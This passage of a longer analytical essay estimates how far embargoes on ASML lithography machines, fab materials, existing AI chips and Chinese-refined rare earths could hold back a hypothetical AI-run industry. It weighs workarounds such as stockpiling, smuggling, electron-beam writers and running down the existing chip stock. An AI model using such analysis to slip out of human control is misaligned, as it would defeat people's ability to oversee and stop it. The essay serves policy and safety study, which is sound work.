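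ASML can probably go faster than 30%. Its output rose by 48% from 2025 to 2026, and its managers told analysts in July that the planned increases need no new buildings or clean rooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of the call. New buildings could add more, though only if Zeiss and the others kept up. The next model, due in early 2027, will also print up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. If ASML could combine a 30% rise in machines with a 13% rise in speed every year, printing capacity would double in 1.8 years, which is still slower than Binder's estimate.

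The shortage means ASML would lose less money by refusing a buyer, because it could sell the withheld machines to the next customer in the queue. It also makes stockpiling hard. A buyer expecting an embargo could stockpile magnets by outbidding other customers for a few months, but it could not get a hundred extra EUV machines at short notice, because the only factory that makes them is sold out.

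### What a refusal would stop

If ASML refused to sell, the supply of new machines would stop, apart from any already shipped. Existing machines, which are tools in the sense of the last section, would keep working. Suppose that lithography limits an AI-run industry's computing power and that, with ASML's cooperation, its stock of chips would have grown by 30% a year, reaching 3.7 times its starting size after five years. With no new machines, chip production would stay constant and the stock would reach 2.3 times its starting size. The industry would lose only 0.7 of a doubling. If the stock would otherwise have doubled every year, the loss over five years would be 2.8 doublings.

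So refusing to sell new machines is a weak measure by itself, because ASML's ordinary pace already holds the industry back. The effect is larger if ASML also stops servicing the machines it has sold. EUV machines need a lot of maintenance because tin from the droplets fouls the mirror nearest the plasma, and lasers, pumps and moving stages wear out. Customers spent €2.8 billion on service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third of ASML's sales.

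There is little public evidence on how long a lithography machine would run without its maker's support. ASML puts the availability of its newest high-NA machines at close to 90% with its own engineers maintaining them, which suggests that a machine left alone would soon have trouble. Older DUV machines, however, last longer than their first owners keep them, and auctions in China were selling used ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. A factory with a hundred machines could also strip some for parts, so the fleet would last longer than any one machine in it.

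The table works through the same five years with different guesses about how fast an unserviced fleet loses capacity.

| What ASML does | Size of the chip stock after 5 years | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sells and services as usual | 3.7 times | none |
| Refuses new machines | 2.3 times | 0.7 |
| Refuses both, and the fleet loses 15% of its capacity a year | 1.9 times | 1.0 |
| Refuses both, and the fleet loses half its capacity a year | 1.4 times | 1.4 |

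In the last case, the fleet would print only about 17 months' worth of its current output over the rest of its life. Stopping both service and sales could therefore have up to twice the effect of stopping sales alone. A factory with an AI trained on ASML's service records and robots able to work inside the machines could lose capacity much more slowly than a factory with neither. It would still need spare parts, such as laser tubes from Trumpf and mirrors from Zeiss, to replace worn or dirty ones.

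These losses are estimated for the case where the industry finds no replacement within five years. China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the best evidence of how long a replacement takes.

### China's attempt to replace ASML

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. In response, the Chinese government started a programme that involves Huawei, several state institutes and thousands of engineers. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah, found that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025.

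The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers had failed to match ASML's size, so they made theirs much bigger to get more power. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team had much help that a fully denied industry would lack. Its core was a group of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from lithography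 machines while cameras over their desks recorded the process. Even so, the optics held the project back because the team could not get mirrors like Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun had to develop its own, which still needed a lot of refinement.

As of October 2026, there are no reports of the prototype making a chip. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that month that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The only new hardware was a light source from the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex, which expects to bring it to market in three to five years.

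Langdao claims an output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company may have measured this at the plasma, before the losses at the collecting mirror, whereas ASML measures after them. Langdao exhibited the device without switching it on. The device converts somewhat more than 2% of its 1,000-watt laser's power into EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 500 watts would need a laser about 25 times as powerful, and more to make up for the mirror losses.

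ASML's history gives some idea of the distance left. Its EUV light sources delivered about 10 watts in 2007 and not much more in 2012. Cymer showed 40 watts in 2013, and ASML had 250-watt sources in volume production in 2018, eleven years after the 10-watt sources. It took eighteen years to get from ASML's first working prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips, in 2019.

The second developer of EUV machines should need less time than the first. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, pointed out to Reuters that China knows commercial EUV is possible, and thought a workable Chinese light source was only a question of time. The specialists interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, were more doubtful. They did not expect a viable Chinese machine within the next decade, and suspected that Beijing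 announces prototypes partly to persuade Washington to relax its controls. Reuters' sources and these specialists may disagree less than it seems, since China could make a few working chips in 2030 and still have no commercially viable machine until the late 2030s.

If the 2030 date is right, China will have taken about eleven years to get from the start of its recruitment drive to the first working chip. Under the last table's assumptions, an industry that gets no new machines for eleven years loses 2.2 doublings.

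An AI-run industry could be quicker or slower than this. It might have millions of designers working without rest, and if AI systems had already worked inside ASML or Zeiss, they would start with knowledge that China had to gain by recruiting retired engineers one at a time. But part of the delay is physical. Suppose that a mirror takes six months to polish, coat and measure, and that getting it right takes five attempts, each drawing on the last. The work would take two and a half years, however fast the designers think. Testing many variants side by side would reduce the number of rounds, but only if the industry had enough polishing machines. And if the embargo were tighter than the one on China, there would be no second-hand parts to copy. I would guess that replacing the machines would still take at least several years, with most of that time spent on the optics.

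### What Chinese factories make with older machines

Meanwhile Chinese chipmakers print with DUV. Immersion machines can go below their single-exposure limit through *multiple patterning*: the factory prints a layer in several passes, each placing its lines between those of the pass before. With enough passes they can make chips of the 7-nanometre class. (The "7" names a generation of chips and doesn't measure anything on them.)

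The extra passes take more machine time and spoil more chips. ASML's forthcoming immersion model will handle 330 wafers an hour, so at four passes a layer it will finish a layer on about 82 wafers an hour, roughly a third of what an EUV machine manages with one pass. If every pass ruins 1% of the chips, 82% of chips with twenty fine layers survive when each layer takes one pass, and 45% survive when each takes four. These percentages are illustrative, because Chinese chipmakers don't publish yields or output for their most advanced chips.

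The method is good enough for products on sale. Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones in October 2026 with a new generation of its own Kirin chips. It is also trying to improve its chips by shortening the connections inside them, and hopes by 2031 to match the transistor density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process. Reaching that density would not by itself make the chips cheap or plentiful.

Most of the immersion machines used for this came from ASML, which is still allowed to sell China some models. In late 2025 these included the NXT:1980Di, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The embargo is therefore partial, and the chips China makes under it show what an industry can do with DUV machines but not EUV.

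Replacing the DUV machines has also been slow. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML can make about 130 in 2026 and, with the planned increase, 169 in 2027. A person familiar with the project said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

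A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The July news does not refute that forecast, despite the article's headline, because five untested machines are not commercial scale. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nanometres. It also reports that Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need.

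Some of the progress also depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the leading Huawei-backed machine uses Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML. A stricter embargo would also have to cut off this supply of lenses.

China is further along with simpler equipment. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment presented new *dry* machines, which work without the water film and print coarser patterns. The company says Chinese factories have processed more than 10 million wafers on its equipment, according to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026), also on iXBT. Advanced chips have many coarse layers, so these machines free the scarce immersion machines for the fine layers.

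### Writing chips with electron beams

An AI-run industry might instead draw chip patterns with electron beams, avoiding light altogether. One proposal is to mass-produce simple electron-beam writers and fill square-kilometre warehouses with millions of them. Each writer steers a narrow beam across the wafer and draws the pattern directly, without a mask or mirrors. Electron beams can draw finer lines than EUV, and chipmakers already use them to make masks. Human firms don't make ordinary chips this way because it is very slow, but an industry that can't buy lithography machines might accept that.

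The time needed for one layer is

t = f D A / I

where D is the electric charge that each square centimetre of the coating must receive, A is the area of the wafer, f is the fraction of it that the beam has to expose, and I is the beam's current. A fairly sensitive coating needs about 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If the beam exposes half of it, the writer must deliver 17.7 millicoulombs.

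| Beam current | Time for one layer of one wafer | Writers needed to match one EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanoampere | 205 days | 1.1 million |
| 10 nanoamperes | 20 days | 113,000 |
| 100 nanoamperes | 2 days | 11,300 |
| 1 microampere | 5 hours | 1,130 |

These times are hard to shorten. Electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam is blurrier. A lower dose makes the pattern ragged, because the number of electrons reaching each spot varies by chance. At 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square 10 nanometres across receives about 310 electrons, and that number varies by about 6%. At a tenth of the dose, it varies by 18%. Splitting the current among thousands of separate beams avoids the blur but makes the machine complicated. The Dutch firm Mapper spent years developing a machine of this kind for wafers and went bankrupt in 2018.

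A simple electron-beam writer drawing fine lines might plausibly run at 10 nanoamperes. At that current, it would take about 7.3 million writers to match the 65 EUV machines that ASML expects to make in 2026. Each writer would have to cost less than $2,400 to compete with ASML on price, but research-grade writers cost more than a million dollars. The proposal therefore falls far short as a way to keep up with the rest of the world's chipmaking.

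Electron-beam writing does better as a way to keep the industry running. A 10-nanoampere writer needs 5.6 hours for one layer of a large AI chip with an area of 8 square centimetres. Twenty fine layers take 4.6 days, so one writer can do about 80 chips a year. If half the chips work, 2,500 writers make about 100,000 good chips a year. By Binder's very uncertain estimate that a server with eight chips replaces about 130 workers, each year's production would do the work of 1.6 million people. Building several thousand machines, each about as complex as a good electron microscope, would be a large but ordinary job for an industry that can already build robots.

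That calculation assumes that DUV machines print the coarser layers. If the embargo covered DUV machines too, the writers would have to draw every layer, and the industry would need several times as many writers, though coarse layers tolerate a stronger and faster beam. The calculation also assumes that the factory can line up twenty layers drawn days apart, and that it has all the other equipment and materials for making chips, which are a separate problem. To double its chip output every year, the industry would also have to double its stock of writers every year.

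Older lithography machines are far more useful than writers to an embargoed industry. One immersion machine making four passes a layer does the work of about 40,000 writers. The industry would therefore probably first try to keep its old DUV machines running and get more of them, and suppliers who wanted to slow it down would have to withhold DUV machines and their spare parts as well as EUV machines.

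## Leading-edge chip factories and the stock of chips already made

Lithography machines are only some of the hundreds of machines in a chip factory, or *fab*. An AI-directed industry that kept its lithography machines running would still have to build fabs around them, learn to run those fabs well, and supply them with chemicals and gases. But it might not need any of this for some years, because it could use existing chips.

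### From wafer to chip

A fab starts with a wafer of very pure silicon. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat it with *photoresist*, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine prints one layer of the circuit into the resist, and a rinse washes away the unwanted parts. Plasma then removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Other machines strip off the remaining resist, polish the surface flat and lay down the next film. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the copper wires that connect them. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and a wafer can spend three months in the fab. Workers then test the chips and saw the wafer apart. An AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory mounted beside it.

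*Yield* is the share of chips that work. If each of a thousand steps goes right on 99.9% of chips, only 37% survive all of them, while at 99.99% about 90% do. Large chips suffer more than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At half a defect per square centimetre, 61% of chips the size of a phone processor (about 1 square centimetre) work, but only 2% of AI chips eight times as large. At a tenth of a defect, the figures are 90% and 45%. Designers soften this by building in spare parts. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on.

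A new fab's first wafers have many defects, and engineers have to trace the causes. Simulation helps only a little, because the steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 can cause a fault at step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. If a wafer takes three months to finish, engineers get only four rounds of full-process experiments a year, each building on the last. They can also send test wafers through just a few of the steps, or try many recipes side by side, but they still have to run the full process to find faults that arise from the interaction of all its steps.

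Building a leading-edge fab takes two to four years, and reaching good yields has historically taken another one or two. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chip, took a little over two and a half years. Robots working day and night could shorten construction. Binder points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and thinks automated crews could put up most structures in three to six months. But equipping a fab is harder than constructing the building. One EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

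### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how much faster leading-edge chip capacity would grow if AI able to do all digital work at ten times human speed arrived tomorrow. The industry body SEMI projects growth of 14% a year. With the AI, the engineer expects 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. At those rates, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

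By this account, AI would remove almost every limit on planning, design, defect analysis and the training of technicians. The remaining limits are physical. Test wafers take months to finish, new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults show up, and ASML's suppliers can't grind mirrors faster. Humanoid robots would add little, because fabs already move and process wafers automatically and need people mainly for repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so owners would want months of proof before trusting robots with repairs.

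The engineer calls the 20 to 30% improvement a guess and gives no calculation linking it to the list of bottlenecks. The post also gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct for 2026. The argument depends on ASML producing machines slowly, and the 260 a year implied by the quarterly figure would be a much weaker bottleneck.

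A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only three years. A fab takes two to four years to build, so nearly all the capacity that opens in that time is already under construction, and even very capable AI could hardly change that. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to later years, which matter more for an embargo. It also counts robots only as replacements for repair technicians in existing fabs, though they could build more fabs and more of the factories that supply them. The engineer would reconsider if ASML's output rose from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, far above ASML's own plans.

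Wafer capacity is also a poor guide to computing power. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI chips have been taking a larger share of the wafers, and each generation does more per chip. Once AI chips use most of the leading-edge wafers, their share will have little room to grow, and growth in computing power will depend much more on new fabs.

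### What a fab uses up

A working fab needs a constant supply of materials, some of which come from very few places.

| Input | Use | Main suppliers | How long it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Takes the printed pattern | A handful of Japanese firms, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Roughly 6 to 12 months |
| High-purity quartz | Makes the crucibles in which silicon crystals grow | Two companies mining at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Indefinitely |
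| Helium | Cools wafers and helps find leaks | Mostly the United States and Qatar | About six weeks as a liquid |
| Neon | Fills the lasers of DUV lithography machines | Gas plants attached to steelworks | Indefinitely |
| Memory stacks | Feed data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Years |

Chipmakers have already faced a sudden loss of neon supply. DUV machines use neon and EUV machines don't, but even the most advanced chips need DUV machines for their coarser layers. Steelworks can capture neon when they separate oxygen from air. Before 2022, Ukrainian firms purified about half the world's chip-grade neon, according to *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog essay on how long a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmaking. In March 2022, after Russia invaded, the two main producers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, shut down. Outside estimates of chipmakers' stocks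 ranged from a few weeks' supply to a few months'. Import prices in South Korea rose more than tenfold, but no large chipmaker is known to have stopped production.

Neon prices had already jumped in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and afterwards laser makers redesigned their machines to use less gas and chipmakers looked for other sources. In 2022 Chinese producers filled much of the gap, and by that autumn SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from within South Korea. The other half of the world's suppliers also kept selling, which they would not do in a full embargo. But neon makes up about 18 parts per million of ordinary air, so any industry with large steelworks can collect it once it has the purifying equipment. Neon therefore looks like a weak chokepoint, because an AI-run industry would need only months of stock to last until it could make its own.

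Hurricane Helene caused a shorter disruption to the supply of high-purity quartz when it closed the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024. The mines reopened within weeks, and chipmakers were little affected. Quartz also does not degrade in storage, so a buyer who expects a shortage can stockpile it.

Photoresist is harder to replace. Its makers guard their recipes, and tiny impurities ruin chips. In 2019 a bad batch cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue in one quarter. According to *The Silicon Leash*, qualifying a new supplier of chip-grade chemicals takes two to three years. Because resist spoils, a fab could hold at most about a year's supply, and after an embargo it might be idle for a year or two while its owners developed a replacement. But the suppliers would have to keep to the embargo. When Japan tightened control of resist exports to South Korea in July 2019, Samsung and SK Hynix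 kept their fabs running, reportedly with some resist from a Belgian venture of JSR.

AI chips need memory stacks, so losing the stacks would stop production of AI chips without affecting other kinds. The stacks were perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). All three companies that make them also supply phone and car makers, so in a shortage they could switch production lines from an embargoed customer to other willing buyers.

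### The "silicon leash"

*The Silicon Leash* concludes from these dependencies that a superintelligent AI would need human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years, but it doesn't derive this figure. The closest thing to a basis for it is ASML's development of EUV, which took 17 years and more than €6 billion. A second developer, such as China now, should need less time.

The essay has better evidence on tacit knowledge. TSMC and Samsung buy the same lithography machines and have comparable research budgets, yet the essay puts TSMC's 3-nanometre yields at over 90% in 2025 and Samsung's at around 50%. Both figures are outside estimates, since neither company publishes its yields. Samsung has been trying to close the gap since about 2018. TSMC gave the American engineers it trained for Arizona 12 to 18 months of hands-on work in Taiwan.

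Still, a fab with a 50% yield makes a little over half as many good chips as one with a 90% yield, a loss of about 0.85 of a doubling. An AI-run industry that doubled every year with yields like Samsung's would therefore be less than a year behind one with yields like TSMC's. A newcomer would probably do worse than Samsung, which has made chips for decades, but it could also accept yields that no company could afford.

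The essay also assumes that the AI would need new chips throughout those 10 to 20 years. This is the weakest part of the argument, because chips are durable, and an industry that loses access to chip factories keeps the large stock of chips it already has.

### How much work the existing chips could do

Epoch AI counts AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same peak rate of 8-bit calculations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total computing power grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million, so the stock in mid-2026 was about 31 million.

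Binder estimates that an eight-chip server can do the work of 130 people, or about 16 per chip. The figure uses Carlsmith's central estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing a worker takes about a quarter of that computing speed on average. At 16 workers per chip, 31 million chips could do the work of 500 million people, about three times the number employed in the United States. The result depends almost entirely on Carlsmith's estimate, whose plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

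| Operations a second to match a brain | Workers replaced per chip | Workers replaced by 31 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1,600 | 50 billion |
| 10^14 | 160 | 5 billion |
| 10^15 (central) | 16 | 500 million |
| 10^16 | 1.6 | 50 million |
| 10^17 | 0.16 | 5 million |

Estimates of the mental work that chips already in data centres could do range from roughly that of Sweden's workforce to that of several human civilisations. The figures in the column should probably be halved, because Binder's speed for the server matches Nvidia's advertised figure for calculations that skip zeros, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips at their ordinary speed, which is half that. This correction is small compared with the ten-thousand-fold range of the estimates.

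Measuring current AI systems avoids the need for a comparison with the brain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own benchmark of how many AI agents a chip can run at once. An H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, ran 1.4 agents. Running 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about six full-time employees. The newer GB300 ran 57.5 agents, equivalent to about 240 employees. Nvidia benefits from showing a large gap between its old and new products. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is only eight times as good as the H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on iXBT. In a test with one large AI model, the GB300 reached only about half the speed that Epoch AI's method predicted.

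Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use the supply of memory stacks to estimate that the hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's best models, or about 8 billion if it ran a cheaper model. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that hardware will amount to roughly 130 million H100-equivalents, each matching one to five employees when running the best models. At that ratio, the mid-2026 stock could work as many hours as about 30 to 170 million people.

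These comparisons are based on hours of work, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. They also cover only mental work. Half a billion digital workers would need robots to do physical work, so in its early years an AI-run industry would probably run short of robots long before it ran short of chips. Binder's transition model reaches 20 million robots around its fourth year, each doing the work of four people. Running them would take about 5 million chips at the central estimate, a sixth of the mid-2026 stock. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, the robots would need 50 million chips, more than the world has.

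### Who holds the chips

An AI-run industry would not have all 31 million. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about a quarter.

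The AI companies themselves hold much less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably somewhat more than 1 million, and both rent most of what they use. If an AI-run industry grew out of one such company, the owners of those rented chips could cut it off without help from ASML or TSMC, as long as people still controlled the buildings. At Binder's central figure, OpenAI's share would do the work of about 27 million people, a twentieth of what the whole mid-2026 stock could do.

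An industry in China would start with around 3 million chips, if China's share has stayed at a tenth. It would also get some from Huawei, whose Ascend chips were roughly 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite export controls. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Smugglers would therefore probably get around a ban on new chips too, at least while people elsewhere could still buy them.

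### How long the chips last

Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, and AI Impacts at five to seven. These figures partly reflect owners' choices, since companies replace chips every few years to stay competitive on cost (Lichtenberg and Kumar 2026, *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*). A newer chip does more work for the same electricity, so the old one is no longer worth the space it takes up. An embargoed industry would have no newer chips to switch to, so it would run the old ones until they broke.

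Failure rates are less well known. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed each year. Many of the chips probably needed only a restart, though chips may fail more often as they age. At 9% a year, just over half the stock would still be working after seven years. The industry could make the stock last longer by running chips slower and cooler, and by repairing servers with parts from dead ones.

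The stock is also young. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so more than 60% of it was then less than a year old. Those chips would reach the short end of Epoch AI's range between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and the long end three years later.

### Chips for robots

Robots need chips too, but mostly not leading-edge ones. The chips that drive motors, read sensors and manage batteries are usually made with processes many generations old, which factories in several countries run with DUV machines. Denying an industry EUV machines or the newest chips would hardly affect the supply of these older chips.

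The robot's brain is harder to supply. Binder puts it in a data centre, which would draw on the existing stock of chips, but chips made on an older process could also do the job. The chip that Tesla introduced in its cars in 2019, made on Samsung's 14-nanometre process without EUV, does about 72 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly a twenty-seventh of an H100. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a robot would need about 14 of these chips, drawing perhaps half a kilowatt. A wafer holds about 230 of them, enough for 16 robots if they all work, so a fab processing 30,000 wafers a month could equip a million robots in about two months. At 10^16 operations a second, each robot would need 140 chips and about five kilowatts, too much for a battery-powered machine.

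An embargo to stop robots rather than data centres would therefore have to cover older fabs as well. These fabs also need photoresist and servicing for their lithography machines.

### When a ban on new chips would start to matter

A ban on new chips matters once the industry needs more computing than its remaining chips can provide. If the chips could do the work of C people on the day of the ban and the industry needs the work of N, that happens after

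t = ln(C/N) / (g + w)

years, where *g* is the growth rate of the industry's needs and *w* is the share of chips that fail each year. Suppose that the industry needs the mental work of 5 million people at the start, that this doubles every year, and that 15% of the chips fail each year, which is pessimistic for an industry that has stopped discarding old ones. The table gives the result for the whole mid-2026 stock and for a tenth of it, about China's share.

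| Operations a second to match a brain | All the world's chips | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 10^14 | 8.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 10^15 (central) | 5.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 10^16 | 2.7 years | at once |
| 10^17 | at once | already short |

Counting the chips at their ordinary speed, as Epoch AI does, takes about ten months off every figure. Delaying the ban would make the figures longer. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection that the number of AI chips will grow tenfold, to about 200 million, by the end of 2028. A stock ten times as large would last 2.7 years longer, so suppliers who waited until then would lose more than they gained, unless the industry's needs had grown just as fast.

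Better software could make the stock last much longer. If the useful work each chip did doubled every year, computing power would grow as fast as the industry's needs, and only breakdowns would shrink the margin between them. At the central estimate, the whole stock would then last about 30 years. Cotra expects such gains to run out, but they would not have to last for decades to keep the industry supplied until it had built its own fabs.

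An industry that already had lithography machines would probably need three to six years to start making its own chips at the pace people manage. If it held all the world's chips and its AI needed as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, it would be making its own chips at about the time the old ones ran short, so a ban on new chips would do it little harm. With a tenth of the chips, the shortage would start after 2.7 years and might last up to three more. A ban by itself would hold back an industry that started with few chips, or one whose AI needed far more computing than Carlsmith's central estimate. Against an industry that already controlled the big American data centres, it would do little for about five years unless the owners could also switch the data centres off.

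## Rare earths, gallium and other metals refined mainly in China

An AI-run industry would probably run short of robots before chips, and robots depend on strong magnets. A humanoid has dozens of motors, and the strongest small motors contain magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the *rare earths*, a family of 17 metals. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the strong magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets. An AI-run industry outside China would depend on the Chinese government allowing magnet exports.

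### Ore is not the bottleneck

Rare earths are fairly common but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. The world produces about 390,000 tonnes a year and has reserves of more than 90 million tonnes, enough for some 230 years at that rate. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much harder mining would get if the economy grew to two, five or ten times its size. The machinery needed for each tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's *grade*, the share of metal in it, because halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock.

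| Metal | Capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths, for their dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is the bulk metal with the most worrying trend. The grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and it would fall to about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and freeing them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so producers can't raise cobalt output on its own.

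Binder wrote this appendix with heavy help from AI and calls it less polished than his main text. It omits better technology and deep-sea deposits, which would lower its figures. Even its worst copper figure is far below the twentyfold increase that barely slowed the economy in Binder's model. A lack of refineries would matter sooner than poor ore, within months rather than after several doublings.

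### Separating the rare earths

Rare earths occur together, in proportions fixed by the ore. Most ores contain mainly cerium and lanthanum, which are cheap. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which is scarce even in good ores, so producers have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of it. A company has to find buyers for the cerium or make a loss, but an AI-run industry could pile it up.

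Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Don Swartz, who runs an American exploration company, estimates that more than 90% of the heavier rare earths now come from Myanmar, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). He has an interest in making the West's position sound weak, but if he is roughly right, China's control over these metals depends mostly on its refineries.

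The refineries have to separate elements that behave almost identically. Rare-earth atoms lose the same number of electrons in solution, and their ions differ mainly in size, with heavier elements forming slightly smaller ions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and stirs the solution with an oily liquid that binds the smaller ions a little more strongly. When the two liquids settle apart, the oil holds a slightly larger share of the heavier elements. The plant repeats this in a long row of tanks, with the oil flowing one way and the acid the other.

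The number of tanks follows from how slight the preference is. Let β be the factor by which one perfect stage changes the ratio of two elements. If a plant starts with a mixture and wants 99.9% purity in both products, the ratio at one end must be about a thousand to one, and at the other end one to a thousand. That is a millionfold difference, so the plant needs at least

N = ln(1,000,000) / ln β

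stages. For neodymium and its neighbour praseodymium, β is about 1.5 with common chemicals, which gives 34 stages. A plant with only 34 would deliver nothing, because it would have to send all its liquid back round to reach that purity, so real plants use several times as many. They also have to repeat the job for each pair of elements they want apart. A full refinery can have more than a thousand tanks, and it can take months after starting up before the liquids settle into steady proportions.

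This work takes experience, though no equipment as exotic as an EUV mirror. According to the IEA, the main gaps in knowledge outside China include data on how the elements divide between the two liquids and the practical know-how for making magnets to industrial standards.

To make magnets, workers turn the oxide into metal with an electric current, melt it with iron and boron, and cast the alloy into thin strips. They mill the strips to a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bake the block until the grains fuse. Plain magnets lose much of their resistance to demagnetisation as they warm, and many are unreliable above about 80°C. Replacing a few per cent of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium lets them work at 150°C or more. A newer process, *grain boundary diffusion*, coats the finished magnet with one of these elements and heats it, so that the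 element spreads along the edges of the grains, where it most improves resistance to demagnetisation. This takes much less dysprosium, but only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals.

### Magnets for a doubling robot population

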